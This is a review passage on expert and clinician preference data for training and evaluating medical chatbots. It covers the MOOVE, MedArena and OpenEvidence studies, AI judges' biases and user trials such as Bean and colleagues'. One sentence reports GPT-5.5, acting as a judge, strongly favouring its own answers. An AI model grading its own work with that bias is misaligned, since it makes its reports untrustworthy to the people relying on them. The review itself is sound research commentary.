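They then recruited people online who had never tutored maths and assigned them at random to different kinds of guidance. After exclusions, 456 people remained. Each saw three worked examples and replied to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and did the same for the expert's reply to the same mistake. The gap is the expert's average score minus the novice's:

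| Guidance | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without the extracts | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the extracts, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from the extracts, with no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

The unrestricted steps from the extracts left a gap 0.52 points smaller than the experts' own framework did. The novices scored about as well as the experts, although the estimate is too uncertain to show that the two groups were equally good.

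Most of this advantage was in caring (a difference of 0.82 points). The difference in usefulness was small enough to be due to chance. Novices with GPT-4o's list had an instruction to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of their replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts' framework includes encouragement only as one option in a long list. The novices may therefore have benefited as much from a clearer instruction as from any hidden knowledge.

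Another test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers gave the guidance to GPT-4o instead of to novices, its replies scored about as well overall with general tips from a college's tutoring website as with the steps from the extracts. The steps from the extracts did better on usefulness, so the experts' replies had added something specific to maths. But the scores GPT-4o gave were less reliable for usefulness, where their correlation with experienced tutors' scores was 0.54, than for caring, where it was 0.79.

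Even so, the study suggests that whether an expert's judgment can be put into words depends partly on who tries. A language model that reads hundreds of an expert's replies may describe a habit that the expert never thought to mention. But Spangher and colleagues' results suggest that even when language models search for criteria at length, the criteria they find still leave something out.

### What a vote leaves out

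Both studies support the claim that people's choices and actions reveal more than their explanations do. The objection to comparisons is narrower. A comparison records an expert's ability to recognise quality in finished work. It gives no direct evidence of what the expert would have noticed or asked while handling the case, when they would have acted or waited, or how they would have recovered from a mistake.

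The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) drew the distinction behind this objection in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, where he argued that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing facts or rules. A weak chess player could learn every maxim a strong player knows and still play badly, because he would not see when each one applied. Another rule about when to apply the maxims would not help, since he would have to know how to apply that rule too. For Ryle, people exercise know-how in what they do, and only incidentally "in saying 'Yes'" to statements that others put forward. Judging is one skill among many, and someone may be good at judging an activity but bad at doing it, or the reverse.

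Yet Ryle also gives an example that favours comparisons. In *The Concept of Mind* (Ryle, 1949), a boy learns to play chess correctly without hearing the rules, by watching others and noticing which of his own moves they accept or reject. Ryle says the boy shows his knowledge in the moves he allows or vetoes as well as in those he makes. A vote for one output over another is a kind of veto, so it can reflect know-how.

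But the boy and his opponent can both see the whole board, and the game goes on after each verdict. Ryle's mountaineer crosses icy rocks in the dark, testing each foothold and adjusting his next step to what he finds. Someone who compared two written accounts of the finished climb could learn which route was better, but not how to test a foothold.

The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge by where it comes from. As Spangher and colleagues explain his terms, somatic tacit knowledge comes from dealing with the physical world and is held in the body. A surgeon's sense of how hard to pull on a stitch would be an example. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people learn it by taking part. Spangher and colleagues mention food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. The inspectors disagreed less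 after reviewing one another's work, but adding rules did not help.

Votes can clearly reflect collective knowledge if the voters belong to the group that holds it. An experienced news editor who prefers one headline is applying standards that colleagues share, whether or not anyone has written them down. But such standards change, so old votes would reflect old standards. Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch give the example of writing a genuine love letter, which has no fixed rule because people keep changing what counts as one. Votes can reflect somatic knowledge only if the rater can see the performance or a result that depends on it. For example, a rater can't judge a surgeon's manual skill from a written plan for an operation.

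The skills in the objection can leave a trace too, but only if the rater sees the right material:

| Skill | What the rater would need to see |
|---|---|
| Noticing | The scene before anyone has picked out the relevant facts |
| Asking | The question, and the answer it received |
| Timing | The order and pace of events |
| Repair | What happened after the first mistake |

A vignette with two finished answers usually contains none of these, but a pair of recordings or long conversations could contain all four. The objection therefore applies to what developers ask experts to compare, not to comparison itself. The reward model must also be able to use what the rater saw. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), researchers used 300 comparisons to train Hopper to do a double backflip. Hopper learned it when the reward model took account of earlier movements. It failed when the reward depended only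 on the present moment, because rotations can't be counted from a single moment.

### Testing the objection

The single backflip is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because the raters' votes supplied only the goal. The raters had no idea how to move Hopper's leg. The agent learned balance and timing from 70 hours of trial and error in a simulator, where it fell over if it moved badly. A chatbot that trains on written cases has no simulated patient to practise on. It can learn to write answers that experts prefer, but it cannot discover that a question would have revealed a blood thinner unless something in its training can answer that question.

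Spangher and colleagues' results are consistent with the objection but do not test it. People judged finished texts, and the data do not show how the writers worked. None of the seven fields is medicine. The results therefore support the claim that choices reveal unstated standards, but they offer little evidence about what experts notice, what they ask, when they act or how they fix what goes wrong.

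They also don't show that paid raters would reveal as much. The researchers are wary of asking people for comparisons, which they regard as more artificial than real decisions. They think people making comparisons tend to fall back on reasons they can state when they know they are being observed. To learn tacit knowledge, they recommend real decisions, correction by a community, and apprenticeship.

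Cho and colleagues come closer, because their experts wrote replies instead of choosing between them, and a reply shows what an expert would do next. But they were responding to a transcript after the event, like a physician with a vignette. Of the 280 extracts available for testing, the researchers excluded 158 because the last few messages did not make the original maths problem clear. A tutor in the session would have known the problem or could have asked.

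The extracts also end with the tutor's reply. GPT-4o's list includes an instruction to check whether the pupil has understood, but the data contain no examples of what an expert does when the pupil has not. No pupil read the novices' replies, so the study could not measure whether anyone learned to solve the problem.

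## What do clinicians reward when they compare two answers?

When a physician marks one of two chatbot answers as better, the vote does not record why. The answer may have been safer, more thorough or just easier to read, but a reward model learns from the vote the same way regardless. To find out what physicians reward, researchers need a second judgment of the same answers.

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed data of this kind from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians evaluate medical answers written by language models. The clinicians read two answers to the same prompt, without knowing which models had written them, and chose the better one. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −2 means an answer is dangerous or seriously misleading, and −1 means it could mislead or leaves out something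 important. The researchers counted both scores as failures.

The data include 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. They cover 13 models and 9,236 prompts, which have a median length of 46 words. About 42% of the prompts resemble vignettes, and many of the others are short clinical questions.

### Are the preferred models safer?

Elhassan and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into one preference score for each model. These are the three most preferred and the two least preferred of the 12 models for which they list results:

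| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The most preferred model failed on harmlessness more than twice as often as the next one. Its lead in the votes was only 0.09, which means it should win about 52% of direct comparisons. The clinicians therefore hardly distinguished between two models whose failure rates differed by 10.8 percentage points. The models' average harmlessness scores, 0.82 and 0.92, would not have revealed the difference either.

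Across all 12 models, the correlation between preference score and harmlessness failure rate works out at about −0.06, or practically nothing. (A chart in the paper gives −0.61, which the listed figures do not reproduce.)

However, the models did not answer the same questions. Different specialties chose models that suited their work, and some questions were much harder than others. For example, the rate of harmlessness failures was 1.4% in reproductive health and 31.2% in pathology. A model that failed at these rates would have an overall rate of about 7% if a fifth of its questions came from pathology and the rest from reproductive health, but about 18% if 56% came from pathology. Differences in the questions alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the top two models. Elhassan and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank models by safety.

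### Are the chosen answers safer?

Individual votes provide a fairer test, because both answers respond to the same prompt. In 5,168 comparisons, the researchers had complete data, including scores for both answers from the clinician who voted. They report that the chosen answer was no safer than the rejected one in 46.0% of cases. But "no safer" includes ties, which made up most of this group:

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Tie | Chosen answer scored lower |
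|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When the two answers differed in harmlessness score, the clinician chose the safer one 93% of the time. When they differed in accuracy score, the clinician chose the more accurate one 97% of the time. These results do not fit well with the paper's conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for safety. If both answers are safe, a clinician has to decide on other grounds, and may be right to prefer the clearer one.

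The figures may also make the votes look better than they are. A rater's overall impression of an answer can influence its score on each criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. A clinician who liked an answer because it was well organised might score it as more accurate too. Scores from a second clinician who had not voted would have been a better check.

The ties may matter more than the contradictions when these votes are used for training. About 42% of the votes contain no information about which answer was less harmful, and a reward model trained only on the votes has no way to separate them from the rest. It may learn to reward whatever decided them, such as clarity, even when the clear answer is dangerous.

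Elhassan and colleagues propose correcting the ranking by reversing a vote when the clinician preferred one answer but scored the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy. This changed the order of the models. In the 5,168 comparisons, however, the rule would reverse at most about 6% of votes and leave ties unchanged.

### What else predicts the votes?

Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different features of the answers predicted the votes. They used a measure called McFadden's pseudo-R², which relies on the same logarithmic penalty as the training of a reward model. A statistical model that always guesses 50% has an average penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69. The pseudo-R² is the share of this penalty that a better model removes:

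> pseudo-R² = 1 − (model's penalty / penalty for guessing)

A value of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 would mean predicting every vote with certainty. The last column below converts each result into the probability that, if given to every winning answer, would produce the same penalty:

| Features | Pseudo-R² | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness scores | 0.551 | 73% |
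| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusing to answer or escalating the case | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

The researchers call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, and conclude that these explain slightly more of the votes than safety does. The separate values for the two groups add up to 1.139, far more than the 0.731 they reach together, so much of what they explain overlaps.

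It is also doubtful that clarity and completeness are surface features, as length is. Both are clinicians' own ratings, and completeness can be a matter of safety. An answer about back pain that recommends ibuprofen without mentioning blood thinners is incomplete and could cause serious harm. The platform's own definition of a −1 includes leaving out key constraints. The result therefore can't show whether clinicians were swayed by presentation or valued thoroughness. A separate result for length alone would have helped distinguish the two.

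The paper found that preferred answers tended to be longer. Among shorter answers, the correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.62, but among longer ones it was 0.01. About half of the longer answers failed on accuracy, compared with a quarter of the shorter ones. Hard questions may simply get longer answers, but long answers also take more time to check, and a busy rater may miss an error.

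### When clinicians bring their own questions

The prompts in MOOVE came with the task. On another platform, MedArena, clinicians type in their own questions and compare answers from two randomly chosen models. They can continue the conversation before voting, and about 20% of the conversations had more than one turn. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,571 votes on 12 models. Only about a third of the questions were about medical facts or evidence of the kind tested in exams. Many of the rest were about treatment, diagnosis, paperwork or how to explain something to a patient.

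Clinicians could give a reason for their vote, and did so 153 times. About a third of these reasons praised depth and detail, although one clinician called an answer "a bit unwieldy" and asked for a brief one. About a fifth concerned accuracy, but clinicians may have cared about it just as much as detail, because someone who finds both answers accurate has no reason to mention it.

MedArena also lets clinicians reject both answers. One clinician rejected both answers about a microscope image of brain tissue, which one of the models had identified as liver. A forced choice would have recorded a win for one of the two wrong answers.

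To test whether style explained the rankings, Wu and colleagues added length, headings, lists, bold text and citations to the Bradley–Terry formula. The models' ratings before and after this adjustment correlated at 0.96. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first place to third, but the order changed little overall. The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804, but length did not significantly predict the votes once the formula included the other features.

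Style can affect votes without changing the ranking much, as long as no model gains much more from it than its rivals. Bold text had a coefficient of 0.631. If two answers came from equally rated models and matched in every other measured feature, one standard deviation more bold text would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 65%. A reward model trained on the individual votes could therefore learn to reward bold text even if the ranking is stable.

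Clinicians who bring their own questions may also have a real patient in mind. This makes their votes more like judgment in real situations, but the votes can depend on facts that clinicians don't enter. MedArena asks them not to enter information that could identify a patient, and they may leave out other facts too. If a clinician rejects an answer because it would not suit the patient, the data will record the vote without the patient details that explain it.

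### Specialists and real questions from practice

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 practising US physicians to judge AI answers to questions from their own specialty that other doctors had asked. Those doctors had submitted the 620 questions to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, during one week in June 2026. The evaluators compared answers from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models without knowing which was which. They made 1,156 comparisons and voted separately on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

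OpenEvidence came first on all five criteria. In the main analysis, physicians rated its answer more accurate than a rival's 24.7 percentage points more often than they rated it less accurate. Its lead for quality of sources was 38.8 points. GPT-5.5 came last on all five criteria, and its answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons.

The next table gives the same measure, wins minus losses in percentage points, according to whether a system's answer was shorter or longer than its rival's:

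| System | Accuracy, when shorter | Accuracy, when longer | Completeness, when shorter | Completeness, when longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 17.2 | 35.9 | 12.1 | 54.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | −23.2 | 2.1 | −41.4 | 29.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −20.9 | 7.1 | −39.1 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −25.5 | 6.1 | −37.1 | 18.4 |

Every system did better when its answer was the longer of the two, even when physicians voted on accuracy. Length alone does not make an answer more accurate, although a longer answer may include a qualification that the shorter one lacks. The pattern suggests that asking experts to vote only on accuracy does not remove the advantage of length. Length does not explain OpenEvidence's lead, however, since physicians preferred its answers even when they were shorter.

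OpenEvidence's involvement is another reason for caution. The company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, though none of the researchers work for it. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 22.6 points among physicians who did not already use the tool, compared with 33.8 among those who did. The lead was only 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench, a public medical test set.

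The questions were real, but the specialists saw little of the situations they came from. The researchers excluded follow-up questions and anything that might identify a patient, and used a language model to reword the rest slightly. Some questions, such as what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass, need little context. For others, the specialist had to judge an answer without knowing why a colleague had asked. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that matching specialties may not capture this context, and that a physician who was treating a patient at the time might score the same answer differently.

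### One answer or two

Clinicians may reward some qualities in an answer only when they see another answer beside it. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one, but students who saw both offered more for the torn one.

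Psychologists call these two situations separate and joint evaluation. The difference between $24 and $20 could have been due to chance, but the reversal between the two situations was highly significant. Hsee's explanation is that some qualities are hard to judge alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. When the dictionaries are side by side, students can compare the numbers of entries, so the number has more influence on the price.

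How hard a quality is to judge depends on what the judge knows. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, describe a test with two CD players. One held more discs, and the other had less distortion, given as a percentage. Students who saw one player at a time offered more for the one that held more discs, while those who saw both preferred the one with less distortion. When the experimenter also told students the usual range of distortion, they offered more for the player with less distortion whether they saw one player or both.

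This suggests that clinicians give more weight to how much a medical answer covers when they compare two side by side than when they judge one alone. A clinician may find a list of five possible diagnoses adequate until it appears next to a list of nine. If only one of two answers mentions blood thinners, the comparison may alert the rater to the other's omission, but comparing answers can also make a sufficient one seem incomplete. Experts should be less susceptible to this than students because they have a better idea of what a good answer contains.

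Another of Hsee's experiments resembles the choice between a short, correct answer and a longer one with mistakes. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw one set of dishes at a time preferred 24 intact pieces to a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. When they saw both sets, they preferred the larger one. Choosing the larger set is sensible, because the buyer can throw the broken dishes away. But a reader can disregard a medical error only after recognising it, so the longer answer may be worse.

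In ordinary use, a clinician or patient usually reads one answer, so a rater who compares two has a point of reference that the user will lack. None of these three clinical studies can show how much this matters, because none randomly assigned clinicians to see one answer or two. Feng and colleagues mention an evaluation by Vishwanath and colleagues in which 12 reviewers scored each answer alone and rated general-purpose models above specialised tools. Feng and colleagues found the opposite, but the two studies also used different questions and different kinds of reviewers.

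### How AI judges compare answers

Researchers have tested the effect of side-by-side comparison more directly on AI judges, which are language models that evaluate other models' answers. Developers use them because they are much cheaper than experts. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had several models judge pairs of answers in two ways. In one, the judge saw both answers and picked the better one. In the other, it scored each answer alone, and the higher score won. The researchers used ordinary pairs and deceptive ones, in which the worse answer looked polished but did not follow the instructions. These are the percentages of verdicts that matched people's:

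| Judge | Deceptive pairs, scored alone | Deceptive pairs, side by side | Ordinary pairs, scored alone | Ordinary pairs, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Side-by-side comparison did better on ordinary pairs but worse on deceptive ones, by 16 percentage points for the weaker judge and only 2 for the stronger one. The researchers also read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but still chose it.

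Later studies found similar problems. In *Pairwise or Pointwise* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues rewrote losing answers to make them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of side-by-side verdicts but only 9% of those based on separate scores. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, judges who scored them separately usually gave them the same score, but judges who compared them side by side declared a tie less than 8% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) found that judges often picked different winners when they repeated a comparison, including between answers whose separate scores were almost the same, so a vote between two such answers contains little information even though it looks decisive.

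Scoring answers separately is not always more reliable than comparing them side by side. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier work in which LLM judges agreed better with people when they compared answers, though length and tone also influenced them more.

Human experts have also done better with comparisons than with rubrics, at least in law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers then either compared pairs of documents or scored them on detailed rubrics. The order from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the rubrics. The comparisons took less than half the time, and AI judges showed the same pattern.

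This result complicates the case against clinicians' votes, because Elhassan and colleagues judged the votes against scores. If experts' scores can be this unreliable, some of the disagreement between votes and scores may come from the scores. However, Yang and colleagues created the three levels by changing the model's instructions, so the better documents may also have been more polished. Unlike the deceptive pairs, these documents do not test what happens when the more polished answer is the worse one.

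AI judges would be a cheap substitute for clinicians if they chose the same answers. In 2024, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues found in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* that AI judges agreed with dietitians on 68% of overall preferences and with clinical psychologists on 64%, compared with about 50% from guessing.

Feng and colleagues repeated this kind of test with newer models, which judged the same pairs of answers as the specialists. They compared the models' rankings of the four systems with the specialists' using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Across the five criteria, tau averaged 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its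 own answers. Combining the three models' judgments did not help and gave a tau of −0.067.

Four systems form only six pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by a third. The judges also used minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. They usually agreed with the specialists about which system was best but tended to exaggerate the differences between systems. They came closest to the specialists' rankings on completeness, where both groups tended to prefer longer answers.

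## Do models that do well on written cases help members of the public?

Clinicians who compare two medical answers can draw on years of training that most people asking a chatbot about their own health don't have. Those people must also decide what to tell the chatbot and what to do with its reply. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, in which 32% of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

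A model might therefore fail these people even if experts would rightly praise its answer to a complete written case. To find out whether it does, researchers have to test people and models together and score the people's decisions.

### An experiment with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) used ten scenarios in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised each one until they agreed on where the patient should seek care. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios also described the patient's daily life and medical history, including irrelevant details, so that participants had to pick out the relevant ones. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and the researchers combined their lists into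 an answer key.

Researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searches the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they considered relevant.

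The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. Science News, in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* (2026), gives the control group's approximate score for naming conditions:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
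| Control group | over 40% | no significant difference from people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots. The four groups did about equally well at choosing a level of care and were right 43% of the time overall. All four tended to underestimate the urgency of their cases.

The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% may overstate how much was lost. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of care is a fairer comparison because models and participants both had to pick exactly one option. The fall there was smaller, but the models were also less accurate at this task. Even when given the whole case, they chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time, so better communication alone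 would not have made them reliable for advice on where to seek care.

### From the full case to the final answer

Bean and colleagues also searched the chats for relevant conditions. This makes it possible to see how much disappeared before the model gave its suggestions and how much disappeared afterwards:

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
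| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The rate fell by 18 to 32 percentage points from the full case to the chat, depending on the model, and by at least another 31 points for every model from the chat to the final answer.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 chats, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked, but the other nine did not. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Each of these details could have pointed to gallstones, but someone without medical training has no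 particular reason to know that.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a vague concern and a case that is ready to assess. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

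The models also made mistakes of their own. In two of the 30 chats, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single phrase that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same chat.

Some participants limited the model's answers by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Others managed the conversation well. When Llama 3 misinterpreted symptoms of renal colic, severe pain usually caused by a kidney stone, one participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

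The later loss happened even though a correct suggestion was on the screen. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then named, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

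This was not entirely the participants' fault, because a chat counted as a success at this stage if the model mentioned a relevant condition at all, even in passing among several wrong ones. *CARE-Bench* gives an example of how a useful point can get lost. A user who feels dizzy receives a reply full of relevant medical content, but the most important part, a specific question, comes only at the end, which a dizzy person may never reach.

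### Two messages about one headache

The cinema scenario describes a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a potentially fatal bleed around the brain. Two participants sent GPT-4o very similar messages about the case, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme example of inconsistency, but they also note that only the second participant said the headache came on suddenly. According to Science News, this participant had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", while the first reported a "terrible headache". In *Medical chatbots*, the biostatistician Lumley (2026) points out that a sudden start is a sign of something very serious, and adds that an important part of a doctor's training is learning which questions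 to ask people who do not know what matters.

On this reading, the missing word is hidden context, like the blood thinner in the painkiller example, and GPT-4o erred partly by not asking for it. The missing word doesn't excuse the advice, because both messages mentioned a stiff neck, which is also a warning sign. Two chats also can't show that the missing word caused the difference, because chatbots often give different answers to the same message. Adam Mahdi, who ran the study, told Science News that nobody knows why such small changes had such a large effect.

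Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, tried to separate wording from facts. They took messages about cancer and health questions from Reddit and had a language model rewrite them without changing the medical content. One version swapped the patient's gender, another removed it, a third added uncertain words such as "maybe", and a fourth added exclamations such as "wow". They also turned exam cases into simulated doctor-patient conversations, then summarized those conversations. Four language models and 36 medical students read the resulting 800 texts and decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed tests or other resources.

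The students recommended care at home more often than the models did, with an average difference of about 37%. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that changes in gender and tone affected the models' decisions more than the students'. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well a decision about the original text predicts the decision about the reworded one.

This measure may be unfair to the models. Mutual information cannot be higher than the variation in the decisions, so a model that ordered tests for every patient, before and after the rewording, would give consistent answers but still score zero. On two of the three questions, the models gave nearly the same answer to every case, so their low scores do not necessarily mean that the rewording often changed their answers. The rewording may also have changed some facts slightly, since a patient who "maybe" has chest pain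 is not reporting quite the same thing as one who has it.

The format of the text affected the students more than the models. The students recommended more care at home and fewer tests when they read a conversation or a machine-written summary instead of the original case. They also agreed with one another least about the summaries. Converting the cases may have hidden or played down some details, so the students may have been responding sensibly to what was left. Either way, this matters for collecting experts' judgments, because the same case can lead to different decisions depending on who or what wrote it up.

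### Could a cheaper test have predicted the results?

Experiments with people are slow, so developers usually rely on exam questions or conversations with simulated patients. Bean and colleagues checked whether either method would have given the same results as their human participants.

The exam questions were 236 items on the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a test set based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. But these scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

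To simulate patients, the researchers had GPT-4o play the participant. It received the scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. The researchers ran ten conversations for each pairing of model and scenario, or 300 in all. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, doing better than real people on both.

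A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios cause trouble. The researchers therefore fitted a line that predicts real users' accuracy on each scenario from the simulated users' accuracy. A slope of 0.33 means that if simulated users did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real users did 3.3 points better on average. These are the slopes, with their margins of error:

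| Chatbot | Level of care | Relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

For relevant conditions, the simulation had no detectable predictive value. The slopes for level of care are harder to interpret. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated users were either right all ten times or wrong all ten times, while real people's results varied much less sharply. This difference would produce a slope well below 1 even if the simulation ranked the scenarios correctly by difficulty. Each slope is also based on only ten scenarios, so a modest relationship remains possible.

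Simulated patients can still reveal a problem, even if they do not measure its size. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, built a test called CRAFT-MD from 2,000 written cases, most of them from MedQA. One language model plays a patient who knows the case and answers questions in everyday language. The model under test plays the doctor, asks questions until it is confident, and gives a diagnosis. Another model marks the diagnosis, and medical experts check a sample of the conversations. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right, with and without four possible diagnoses to choose from:

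| What GPT-4 had to work with | Four choices | No choices |
|---|---|---|
| The written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation with the simulated patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| A summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Only the patient's first description | 52.0% | 13.3% |

GPT-3.5 and two smaller models also did worse in conversation than on the written case. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the method to neurosurgery exam questions and also found lower accuracy in conversation.

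The summaries put everything the patient had revealed into one paragraph, so GPT-4 no longer had to piece together facts from many messages. Yet they recovered only 4.2 of the 19.3 points it had lost when it had four choices, and almost none of the loss when it had no choices. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from facts that never came up in the conversation. Dermatologists who read a sample of conversations about skin disease judged that GPT-4 had collected a complete history in 71% of them.

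Some of the loss may instead come from a difference in vocabulary. Every written case contained technical medical language, but the simulated patient used it in only about 7% of the conversations. Johri explains in Harvard Catalyst's *How Good Are AI 'Clinicians' at Medical Conversations?* that medical terms and buzzwords in exam questions make diagnosis easier. A model that has learned to link such words to a disease may struggle when a patient describes the same symptoms in ordinary language.

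The simulated patients also gave relevant and complete answers 94% of the time, and they never felt embarrassed, got bored or forgot anything. Real users are likely to leave out more information. But when GPT-4 asked a sensible question that the written case did not cover, the simulated patient sometimes denied having the symptom, which could unfairly mislead the model.

Such tests are appealing because they are fast. Johri and colleagues could run 10,000 conversations in two or three days, and estimate that people would need about 500 hours to play the patients. That makes simulation a reasonable way to catch obvious failures early, but it does not replace a trial with people. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Mahdi compares such a trial to the clinical trial of a new medicine.

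### Newer models and people with real symptoms

Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 to act out an illness described in a vignette, so they lacked the fear or pain that might make a real patient more careful, or less clear. They could not check whether their neck felt stiff or notice a symptom that the scenario left out. All ten scenarios involved fairly common conditions, and the results might differ for rare ones. The models date from 2024, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical tests, but did not know whether the people using them would benefit.

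The largest later study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), involved people with symptoms of their own. It offered Fitbit app users a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. In one, users led the conversation, as they do with most consumer chatbots. In the other four, the model interviewed them before giving its final list of possible diagnoses.

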